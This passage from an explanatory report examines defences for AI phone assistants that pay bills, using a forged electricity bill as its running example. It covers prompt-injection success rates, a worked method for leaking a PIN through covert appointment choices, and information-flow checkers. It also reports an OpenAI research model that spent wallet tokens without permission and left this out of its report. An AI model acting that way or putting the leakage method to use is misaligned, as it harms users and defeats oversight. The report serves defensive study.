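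The type of task also affects how often attempts to deceive an assistant succeed. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Newer models generally do better, but a phone assistant that taps through apps works in the riskier of these two settings.

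The attacker's skill still matters. In a public contest in November 2026, recorded in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants broke the most resistant model on 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant on 11.4%. The contest wasn't limited to prompt injection, so these rates don't measure how often a forged bill would deceive an assistant. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. Most would-be fraudsters might also fail, unless they could copy an attack from someone more capable.

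### Taking away the power to pay

An injected instruction can do little if the assistant lacks the authority to carry it out. For example, the assistant could fill in the payment and leave the user to press Pay, as Gemini did at the checkout in Singh's test. Confirmation would stop the forged bill if the user noticed that the account number was wrong, but it doesn't stop attacks that need no payment. In EchoLeak, the attacker needed only Copilot's ability to put an image in an answer, which hardly anyone would think of as permission to send data.

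Spending limits reduce the possible loss but don't identify the payee. The forged $120 bill is within a $150 cap. Confining the assistant to a few apps also reduces what a fraudster can reach.

Isolation of this kind matters for agents that run code. Forough and colleagues cite an experiment in which over 75% of malicious commands succeeded against agents that ran without a sandbox. But in the bill example, the user wants the assistant to make a bank transfer, so removing every permission that a fraudster could misuse would also remove the one that the task needs.

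### What the boundary can check

pKVM can't refuse the fraudulent payment, because it works with memory pages and their owners and has no information about bills. Like any boundary that only isolates memory, it will pass a well-formed request for $120 whoever the payee is. Software at the edge of the vault could compare the payee in each outgoing request with a trusted list. Such rules can be effective, but they are an additional control that can fail in its own ways, and they need information about what the user authorised.

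Forough and colleagues reach much the same view in their survey of *confidential computing*, the use of hardware to protect data while software processes it. They consider four kinds of adversary, which the examples below apply to the electricity bill.

| Adversary | Example | Where hardware helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | A fraudster sends a forged bill | It keeps other data in the domain secret from the system's operator | The model may believe or obey the bill |
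| Neighbour on the same computer | Another customer's program shares the cloud server | It blocks direct reads of memory, though not completely | Timing and other side channels |
| Operator of the infrastructure | An intruder controls the server's hypervisor | It protects the data, the model and the running code | Denial of service, false answers from outside services, and data that has left the domain |
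| Compromised agent | A bill-comparison agent passes on a false payee | It can establish which code the agent runs and protect messages in transit | The agent may still send false information |

On a phone, a compromised Android has much the same role as the operator, the adversary that confidential computing mainly targets. Forough and colleagues conclude that, against the outside attacker, hardware can't prevent "unsafe but faithfully executed plans", a phrase that fits the payment to the fraudster.

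They trace the difference to how agents make decisions. In an ordinary online service, a programmer writes the rules in code, and the service checks each request against the caller's credentials. An agent's model decides which tools to use, based partly on the text it has just read. The user's authorisation may exist only as a sentence such as "pay my electricity bill", which doesn't name an account.

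The problem grows when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the assistant asks a bill-comparison agent to check the amount, and that agent asks a payment agent to send the money. Attestation can show which code each agent runs, but Forough and colleagues found no standard way to prove that the final payment stayed within what the user had approved. An agent in the middle could change the payee, through malice or a misunderstanding, and still present a valid certificate.

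Hardware also can't correct a model that was corrupted before it entered the secure domain. If someone had tampered with the model's training so that it favoured a particular payee, the model would still pass attestation and run exactly as loaded.

### An agent that nobody deceived

An assistant can also misuse its authority when no stranger has tried to influence it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal research model had spent test cryptocurrency without permission (summarised in Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*).

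On 26 June, OpenAI's staff asked the model to update a trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Running code there costs a small fee in test tokens. The staff hadn't given the model a wallet with tokens, or permission to spend any. The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public. A recovery phrase is a set of words that lets anyone who knows it spend what the wallet contains. The model found a wallet with enough tokens and used it to pay the fees.

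Internal logs show that the model considered whether it was allowed to do this and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI saw this reasoning as the main risk, because the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of asking the wallet's owner.

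The harm was tiny, and a research model in an internal test may behave differently from a consumer product. OpenAI had published 19 incidents of various kinds by then, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks its agents had performed. The case still matters because no outsider tricked the model. No text in its input told it to take the tokens, so even a model that could perfectly tell information from instructions might have done the same.

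A phone assistant could face a similar choice if the bank declined a $120 electricity payment because the current account was nearly empty. Suppose the assistant has access to the savings app, so it pays from there and reports only that it has paid the bill. The electricity company gets the right amount, but the user never agreed to use the savings. A secure domain would protect the assistant's data throughout, but it would not stop the payment.

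In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said it made the change because it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI responded to the wallet incident by blocking internet access in similar tests and monitoring all of the model's activity. An assistant that pays bills needs a connection, so monitoring is more practical on a phone. The monitoring also can't depend on the assistant's own account of what it did. OpenAI discovered the spending only on 25 September, three months later, when it audited earlier runs. Android's log of AppFunctions calls would at least record that the assistant had used the savings app, because system_server writes the log and the assistant can't leave an entry out.

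## Rules on what may leave and what the assistant may do

Software at a domain's edge enforces *outbound controls*, which are rules on what data may leave the domain and who may receive it. According to Ang and Jiang, AISeal's outbound controls should let only the final answer cross from the vault to Android. But the model writes that answer, so if a forged electricity bill leads the assistant to put the user's six-digit banking PIN in the payment reference, the PIN leaves the vault as part of the answer.

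A filter could search each answer for the PIN, but it would miss one that the assistant spelled out in words or split between two messages. A message can also reveal a secret without containing any part of it.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The *confinement problem* is how to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer can point to the wrong result, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

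In one of Lampson's examples, a program leaks a customer's data through the bill. The program's owner charges for its use and gets a copy of each bill, so the program can encode the data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting it to zero takes much more work. Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, such as the bill, from *covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information at all. For example, a program can make the computer alternately busy and idle, and another program can read the pattern as a message.

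A program that contacts no other program can't leak data, but an assistant restricted this way couldn't make payments. Under Lampson's more practical rule, the customer determines everything the program sends through these channels. In the electricity example, the phone's software would fill in the payment's amount, date and reference, so the model would have no choices it could use to leak data. A less demanding option is to allow some leakage but limit its rate.

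Suppose a fraudster poses as the electricity company's metering service and offers the assistant eight appointment times, numbered 0 to 7. Choosing one of eight conveys 3 bits. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, so it needs about 20 bits:

```
one choice of eight:  log2(8)         = 3 bits
six-digit PIN:        log2(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits
seven choices:        7 × 3           = 21 bits
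```

A deceived assistant could leak a six-digit PIN by choosing seven times among eight appointment slots. For the PIN 483920, it could convert the number to base 8, which gives 1661120, and choose slot 1, then slot 6, and so on. After each choice, the fraudster claims that the appointment has fallen through and offers eight new ones. Six choices would allow only 262,144 combinations, too few to cover every six-digit PIN. Each reply contains only an ordinary appointment time, so a filter finds nothing.

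Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, lists many other ways to hide data in messages to an approved recipient, including invisible characters, extra spaces and the timing of messages. Metere's proposed checker removes what it can and gives each recipient a budget of suspicious bits that refills slowly. It can't stop the leak entirely, because sending or not sending a message conveys one bit. With a budget of 3 bits a day, stealing the PIN would take a week. That is slow enough to protect a one-time code that expires in minutes, but not a PIN that may stay the same for years.

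### Labels for readers and trust

*Information-flow control* labels data when it arrives, instead of searching answers for secrets, and tracks the labels as software combines the data and passes it on. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which limit where sensitive data may go, from integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

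Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use both. One label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and the other marks it as trusted or untrusted. For a combination of x and y, the labels are:

```
readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
trusted(x + y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)
```

Only people who may read both pieces may read the combination, and one untrusted piece makes the whole untrusted. In the electricity example, the labels might be:

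| Data | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Yes |
| The emailed bill | User, electricity company, bank | No |
| The company's bank account, which the user saved earlier | User, electricity company, bank | Yes |
| A letter from the hospital | User, hospital | No |

The *checker* is an ordinary program that runs outside the model and compares these labels with a policy before any action takes place:

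1. The user says "Pay my electricity bill". The checker labels the request as trusted.
2. The assistant opens the emailed bill. The checker labels its contents as untrusted, because anyone can send an email.
3. The assistant proposes to pay $120 to the account number in the email. The policy requires a trusted payee, so the checker blocks the payment.
4. The assistant proposes to pay the saved account instead, and the payee passes. The amount still comes from the email, so the policy needs a rule for it, such as accepting untrusted amounts up to $150.
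5. A hidden line in the email tells the assistant to copy the hospital letter into the payment reference. Only the user may read a combination of the bill and the letter, so the checker blocks the reference from going to the bank.

The checker does not have to detect that the email is forged. It would also block a genuine change of bank details until the user updated the saved account.

Labels can also stop the appointment trick. If the model has read the PIN, every appointment time it chooses inherits the PIN's label, so the checker blocks the reply even though no digit of the PIN appears in it.

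But this strictness complicates step 4. A model's output can depend on anything it has read, so a cautious checker labels everything the assistant produces after opening the email as untrusted, including its choice of the saved account. The checker would then block payment of any bill the assistant had read. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, avoid this by keeping the email away from the model that chooses the actions.

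### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models and an interpreter, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the email but can't use any tools. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags each value with its source. For the electricity bill, the program might be:

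```
bill   = find_email("latest electricity bill")
amount = quarantined_model("How much is due?", bill)
payee  = saved_payee("electricity company")
pay(payee, amount)
```

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a line to this program, but it can make the quarantined model return a false amount. The interpreter therefore checks the amount's tag against a policy before making the payment. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeeded. With the policies on, none succeeded, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks.

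Papers disagree on how much usefulness CaMeL loses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and that agents complete about as many tasks with it as without it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) found that CaMeL worked much better with GPT-5 than with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

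CaMeL is well suited to paying a bill, which in AgentDojo takes two predictable steps, reading a file and sending money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all do, for example because a checkout page requires a login first. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model. No attacks succeeded either, but that is little reason to use a system that completed no tasks.

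App screens are also difficult because the planning model has to prepare for whatever might appear without seeing it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to operate a computer by clicking and typing. To cover events such as cookie notices and failed clicks, its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

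An attacker could still steer the assistant into one of the prepared branches. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it. Policies are hard to apply to clicks because the same click could pay a bill or delete an account. A function that takes a payee and an amount is therefore much easier to protect than the electricity company's ordinary screen.

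### FIDES: hiding untrusted text

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model decide one step at a time. When a tool returns the email, FIDES stores the untrusted text under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The model doesn't have to read the text to tell another tool to use it.

The planning model can get information about the hidden text by querying a quarantined model and restricting the form of the answer. For example, the query might be whether any of the last three emails is an electricity bill, with only yes or no allowed as an answer. An email's author can then influence the plan by at most one bit, which a policy may accept. This applies Lampson's limit on capacity to information a stranger sends in rather than information that leaks out.

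Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without restricted answers. There were 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The result is partly due to the researchers marking as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a phone has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

The checks also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

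| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling hidden text. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and current models would probably do better. But a better model still can't complete tasks that the policy forbids, such as the many banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

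*APPA* (2026) describes a system that suggests permitted ways to continue a task after it blocks an action. On one benchmark, the system completed 64% to 77% of tasks and stopped all 720 attacks. On another, it completed only 35% of tasks without these suggestions.

### GAAP: permission for each item and recipient

CaMeL and FIDES trust the planning model as long as it receives only trusted text, whereas GAAP, by Stanley and colleagues, trusts no model. GAAP stores each item, such as the electricity account number, under a name, and gives the planning model only the names unless the user agrees to share more. The user gives permission for a particular item to go to a particular recipient.

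The first time the assistant's plan would send the account number to the electricity company, GAAP pauses, prompts the user for permission and saves the answer. If a later plan would send the number to a fraudster's website, the saved permission doesn't apply, so GAAP prompts the user again. GAAP also keeps a log of what each recipient has received. Because the electricity company now has the account number, receipts from the company may contain it. If the user asks the assistant to forward a receipt to a flatmate, GAAP checks whether the flatmate may have the number.

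Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP blocked every attack. Without protection, all seven succeeded on at least some tasks, and five still did when a second model judged each action.

GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on Li and colleagues' harder tasks, but those two tests assumed that the user approved every disclosure. With GAAP, tasks took 188 seconds on average instead of 28, and model fees were 2.9 times as high. Saving the user's answers reduced the number of questions GAAP asked from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, and from 57 to 7 in one task.

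GAAP limits where data goes but not what the assistant does with its authority. If the user has already allowed the bank to receive everything in the payment request, GAAP may not stop a forged bill from redirecting the $120. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with systems that protect integrity, which could check the payee.

### Aura: a mediator between agents

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that assigning sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the loss of usefulness. Zou and colleagues divide work in a similar way in Aura, their proposed phone system for agents:

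- The *System Agent* interprets the user's request and plans the task, but can't operate other developers' apps directly.
- Each *App Agent* runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs, such as an account number and an amount.
- The *Agent Kernel* passes all messages between them and enforces the rules. It runs in a trusted execution environment, and the phone verifies it at start-up. If the verification fails, no agent can run.

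In the bill example, the System Agent gets the bill from the mail app's agent. The Agent Kernel tags the account number as tainted, and anything an agent derives from it keeps the tag. Payments are on a list of critical operations, so the Agent Kernel pauses and asks the user before a payment uses a tainted account number. Each App Agent can contact only the internet domains on its signed list, so the electricity company's agent couldn't send the bill to a fraudster's server.

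Some of Aura's checks follow fixed rules, but a language model judges whether each critical operation fits the user's request. A well-written forgery might fool that model too. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the model blocked a harmless task by mistake.

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 26 of 35 | 27 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| High-risk tasks where the defence failed | 19 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
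| Average time per ordinary task | 441 s | 513 s | 69 s |

The middle row is weak evidence about prompt injection, because only ten of the 45 high-risk tasks involved it and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Aura's advantage came from the other 35 tasks, which covered risks such as unethical requests and the handling of private information. Doubao's failure rate of about 40% and Aura's 4.4% are therefore not rates of successful injection.

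The comparison also favours Aura in speed and reliability, because Aura called ready-made functions on a simulated phone while Doubao had to interpret apps' screens. The simulation didn't test whether real hardware would protect the Agent Kernel either.

### Putting the checker in a secure domain

A secure domain can protect the checker from the host. If Android enforces the rules itself, an attacker who takes over its kernel can edit them. If the checker instead runs in a protected virtual machine, pKVM stops the attacker from changing the checker's code, labels or list of permitted recipients while it runs. As with the record of paid bills, the attacker may still be able to restore an older copy of the list from storage, perhaps one that includes a recipient the user has since removed.

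The checker also needs protection from the assistant. Metere assumes that nobody has tampered with the checker. But in a shared vault like AISeal's, an attacker who used the assistant to take over the guest's kernel could rewrite the checker, unless it ran in its own guest.

Even a well-protected checker controls only what passes through it. A compromised Android system can still falsify an email before it reaches the checker or a payment request after it leaves.

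### Wrong labels, broad permissions and open-ended tasks

A checker enforces its labels even when they are wrong. If the user had saved a fraudster's account as the electricity company's, the checker would treat it as trusted. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. GAAP relies on each tool's description to identify who receives the data, and a careless description could leave out a recipient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's trust in the user's first request. A user who pastes a forged email into that request gives the fraudster's text directly to the planning model.

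Chung and Badhe's audit found that permissions can also be correct but too broad for the task. *SoK* (2026) adds that flows that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, the assistant might be allowed to copy the hospital letter into a notes app, and the app might share it with a flatmate. Labels also miss some indirect clues. FIDES doesn't prevent an observer from learning something from the order in which the assistant uses its tools, and *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) warns that an agent's legitimate actions on the web can reveal private information without sending it.

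The hardest tasks are those in which the choice of action has to depend on untrusted text. *AutoDojo* sorts Li and colleagues' 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open: 18 are fully specified, 30 leave out a detail and 12 leave the action itself open. "Pay my electricity bill" leaves out a detail, the amount. "Deal with the letter from the electricity company" leaves the action open, since the company might be asking for a payment, a meter reading or a phone call. The letter's author then has a large influence on what the assistant does.

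AgentDojo has a task of this kind, in which the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, so an attacker's instructions worked as well as the genuine ones. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed systems had trouble with the same few cases, and attributes this to a limit of information-flow control itself.

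A checker can refer such cases to the user. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that run commands on a computer. Its agent completed 88.2% of knowledge tasks when it could request approval for actions that broke the policy, and 58.8% when the checker blocked them.

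## Approving payments and other irreversible actions

When a checker refers the $120 payment to the user for approval, that approval is useful only if the screen shows the real payee and the user reads it. Malware in Android can change what the screen shows, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

### Hiding a card number and limiting its use

An assistant that never sees a card number can't leak it, but may still be able to spend money from the card. A payment product therefore needs one control to hide the number and another to limit how the assistant can use the card.

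ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, has both. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that it works first in dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. If the electricity company takes cards on its website, a payment goes roughly like this:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet, which is necessary only once.
2. A dot prepares the payment on the company's website.
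3. The user reviews the purchase, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
4. The card network issues a *payment token*, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The company charges the token, and the charge lands on the real card.

The token hides the card from both the dot and the company. Only step 3 stops a deceived dot from paying a fraudster.

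The wallet may not work for this bill yet. It is limited to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, and a company's fraud filter may decline a legitimate purchase because an agent made it (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Some companies, including Amazon and United Airlines, deliberately block purchases by agents.

Tokens can also carry limits. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, written for merchants that sell through ChatGPT, describes a token that can be used only once, for up to a maximum amount, before it expires.

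| Control | What it prevents | What a deceived assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment token | Theft of the card number | Pay a fraudster with the token |
| Key in protected hardware | Copying of the key | Request a signature on a payment to the fraudster |
| $150 spending limit | A $12,000 payment | Pay the fraudster $120 |
| Approval bound to one payee and amount | A change to either after approval | Propose the fraudster as payee beforehand |

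To bind an approval to a specific payment, the user's key signs a message that contains the payee's account number, the amount and a reference for the bill. The bank compares this message with the payment it receives. If malware changes the account number after the user approves, the payment no longer matches the signed message and the bank can refuse it.

### What a trusted path adds

A *trusted path* is a display and input route that the host operating system cannot forge. Suppose the assistant has prepared a genuine $120 payment to the electricity company, but an attacker controls Android's kernel and wants the money.

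An ordinary confirmation window does not stop the attacker, who can change the account number in the payment while the window still shows the company's name, or press Pay while the user is away.

A fingerprint or face check makes the attack harder. If software in TrustZone checks the fingerprint and the signing key works only after a match, the attacker has to wait for the user. But Android still draws the screen and supplies the message for signing, so when the user touches the sensor to approve the electricity bill, the attacker can submit a payment to another account instead. The signature then proves that the user touched the sensor, but not which payee the user saw. Developers can also let a key work for a set period after each check, and one touch might then cover several payments.

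Android Protected Confirmation, available on supported phones since Android 9, was designed for this situation. It shows the message on a screen that software in the trusted execution environment (TEE) controls. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, this gives high confidence in the user's approval even if an attacker has compromised the kernel. For the electricity bill, it would work as follows:

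1. The banking app requests confirmation of a text such as "Pay $120 to the electricity company, account 5512".
2. ConfirmationUI, a program in the TEE, displays the text under a fixed header.
3. The user double-presses a button. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* forbids wiring that would let Android's kernel imitate the press.
4. ConfirmationUI issues a cryptographic token for the text. The phone's protected keystore requires this token before it will sign with the banking app's key.
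5. The bank checks the signature and the key's attestation certificate, which must show that the key requires trusted confirmation.

According to Google's archived developer guide *Android Protected Confirmation*, the signed data includes the text the user saw and any extra data from the app. The protected screen doesn't show the extra data, so a bank that took the account number from the extra data would have to check that the number matched the text. Otherwise, an attacker could show the user one account number and get the bank to pay a different account.

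The attacker can still request confirmation of a payment to their own account just when the user expects to pay the electricity bill. The protected screen would show the attacker's account number, but the user would have to notice that it was the wrong one.

The comparison changes if Android is sound and the forged email has deceived the assistant:

| Confirmation | Attacker controls Android | Assistant proposes the fraudster's account |
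|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window | Attacker can forge both the display and the tap | User sees the false account number and may approve it |
| Fingerprint or face check | Attacker can swap the payment when the user approves | Same, with proof that the user was there |
| Protected display | User sees the payment that the key will sign | Same, with proof of the text that the user approved |

A protected display therefore adds little protection against a false payee. The bank could help more by supplying information that does not depend on the forged email, such as the name of the account's owner or a warning that the user has never paid this account before.

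Google has since deprecated Protected Confirmation, meaning it discourages new use and may remove the feature. Google's engineers explained why in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a change copied in OmniROM, an Android-based operating system. They said that phone makers had to maintain a lot of display code in the TEE, that the code differed between devices, and that few app developers used the feature. They recommended keys that require a fingerprint or similar check, though they acknowledged that these are less secure, and said they were exploring alternatives.

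No replacement appears to have reached phones by December 2026, and Google doesn't appear to have announced a trusted display for protected virtual machines. Building one would be difficult because Microdroid has no graphics, and pKVM would have to give a guest the display and touchscreen without letting Android draw over the guest's window or fake a touch. For now, even an assistant that runs entirely in AISeal's vault would have to get the user's approval through a screen that Android controls.

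Google says that Gemini is "designed to require user confirmation" before it buys anything. A notification that the user can't dismiss also appears while Gemini is operating an app. Both features help a user catch Gemini's mistakes, but an attacker who controls Android's kernel could hide or alter them.

### What signed mandates prove

The electricity company and the payment firms can't see the user's screen, so they need other evidence that the user authorised the assistant. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, provides it through *mandates*, signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) could not find a complete public deployment to test for *Beyond the Mandate*, so they built their own.

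In AP2, the merchant first signs a *checkout*, which here would state that the customer owes $120 for November. The agent then needs a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the payment firms. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout. If anyone changes $120 to $1,200, the hash no longer matches.

The user can approve the exact checkout or, since version 0.2 in April 2026, set limits and let the agent pay later while the user is away. To set limits, the user approves *open* mandates, which might allow payments of up to $150 to the electricity company. The agent later uses its own key to sign *closed* mandates for the actual bill, and the recipients check that the bill falls within the limits.

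AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the checks as follows:

| Signed item | Who signs | Who checks it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Electricity company | The company, when the agent returns it | The company issued this bill for this amount |
| Open mandates | User, or an agent provider that the recipients trust | Electricity company and payment firms | Someone they trust vouches for the limits |
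| Closed Checkout Mandate | The same, or the agent within an open mandate | Electricity company | The agent may accept this checkout |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The same, or the agent within an open mandate | Supplier of the payment credential, card network, payment processor | The agent may pay for this checkout |
| Receipts | Electricity company and payment processor | Anyone who examines a later dispute | They accepted or rejected the mandates |

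If the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf, the electricity company has to trust that the provider showed the user the right bill.

AP2 calls the screen where the user approves a mandate the *Trusted Surface* and forbids the use of a language model there. This stops a manipulated model from rewriting the approval request, but it doesn't make the screen a trusted path, because an ordinary Android program without a language model would meet the requirement, and an attacker who controls the kernel could still forge what it displays. Aviv and colleagues treat accurate display as a separate security requirement, because a signature can't show that the screen was accurate.

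The signatures also don't prove that the agent made a good choice. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested the effect of false factual claims in product listings, such as claims about stock. With one of Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite models, these claims led the agent to choose a more expensive product 73.3% of the time. The claims contained no instructions, and every signature remained valid. The paper's own defence can block other attacks by comparing the purchase with what the merchant displayed. Here the two match, so the defence can only ask the user to confirm spending that the original request didn't authorise.

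A fraudster who managed to register as a merchant could likewise sign a false $120 electricity bill. An open mandate would block the payment only if whoever built it had limited payment to the real company.

Mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute. They help a user whose agent paid without authority, but may hurt a user who approved the fraudster's account after the assistant proposed it, since the records would show a valid approval.

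### Do people notice wrong details?

The most discouraging result comes from *Hacking in the Blind* (2016), an online study that 987 people completed. In six groups totaling 484 participants, the researchers altered a value on the screen as the participant confirmed it. The attack succeeded against 90% to 96% of participants, depending on the group. The alterations took at most a quarter of a second, so this is a harsher test than a payment request that stays on the screen until the user responds.

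*IntegriScreen* (2020) had participants enter bank transfers, including the recipient's long account number, while software secretly altered some of the details. The researchers simulated 56 attacks, and participants caught and corrected 12 of 15 alterations of one kind. The sample is small. The participants had also just typed the details themselves, whereas a user who asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill may never have seen the correct account number.

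People who supervise agents can also miss problems even when they work hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked an agent's programming work. They ran tests and inspected results, but often didn't get the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success in finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, someone who checks only the amount and due date on a forged bill may feel as confident as if they had also checked the account.

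*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear; some cases had both problems. Because the paper examined only incidents, these figures don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, but they do suggest that frequent requests can lead people to turn them off altogether.

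For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired. An assistant that stopped asking about new payees after ten quick approvals would make this mistake.

### Confirming every action or setting limits

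Confirmation can improve decisions even when people dislike it. In *When Friction Helps* (Chen, Lougaris and colleagues, 2026), 109 people played Connect Four on a blockchain. In some games they had to confirm each move in a digital wallet, and in others the software submitted moves automatically. Participants preferred the automatic version and thought they played better with it. But the 39 people in the more carefully balanced part of the experiment won 21.2% of games with confirmation and 9.5% without.

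Confirmation also let players change their minds. Chen and colleagues compared 66 cancelled moves with their replacements and found that the replacement was better in 30 cases, equally good in 21 and worse in 15. But the players were reconsidering their own moves in a game they were following closely, and someone who has handed a bill to an assistant is likely to pay less attention. The difference in win rates is also only just statistically significant.

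Confirming every step also removes much of the reason to use an assistant. One of the eight participants in the early part of the research for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) would rather do a task alone than check each of the agent's steps. Six said that being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to check.

Standing limits let the assistant act without asking, as long as it follows rules the user set earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that MoonPay's PayBox wallet can restrict an agent to purchases under $100 or notify the user before each one. Visa and OpenAI plan to offer spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects the wallet's users to eventually hand over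 purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or dates.

However, rules that users write themselves may be too loose. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review actions automatically. But approval did not work well by itself either, since a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

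Letting the assistant decide when to ask for approval isn't a good alternative. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate computers through their screens. When the evidence that an action would do harm was in an email the task didn't require them to open, agents opened the email in 0% of runs in one set of tests and 6% in the other. They completed the harmful action in 98.7% and 92.7% of runs, respectively.

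For the electricity bill, a narrow standing limit is probably safer than a monthly confirmation. The user could allow one payment a month, up to $150, to the account saved for the company. Ordinary software can enforce this without reading the email. It would refuse the forged bill even if the user would have approved it out of habit. A new account number or a larger amount would still need the user's approval, but such requests would be rare, so the user might read them properly. If malware controls Android, the bank would have to enforce the limit, because the attacker could change a limit stored on the phone.

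### Sent email and account changes

A card payment can sometimes be undone through a dispute, but a sent email can't. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*).

Suppose the forged bill includes a request for proof of address, and the assistant replies with a bank statement. The fraudster will keep the statement even if asked to delete it. Researchers have begun to study how to repair such damage. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people each rated agents' responses to ten situations in which an agent had already done harm, such as sending a spam email.

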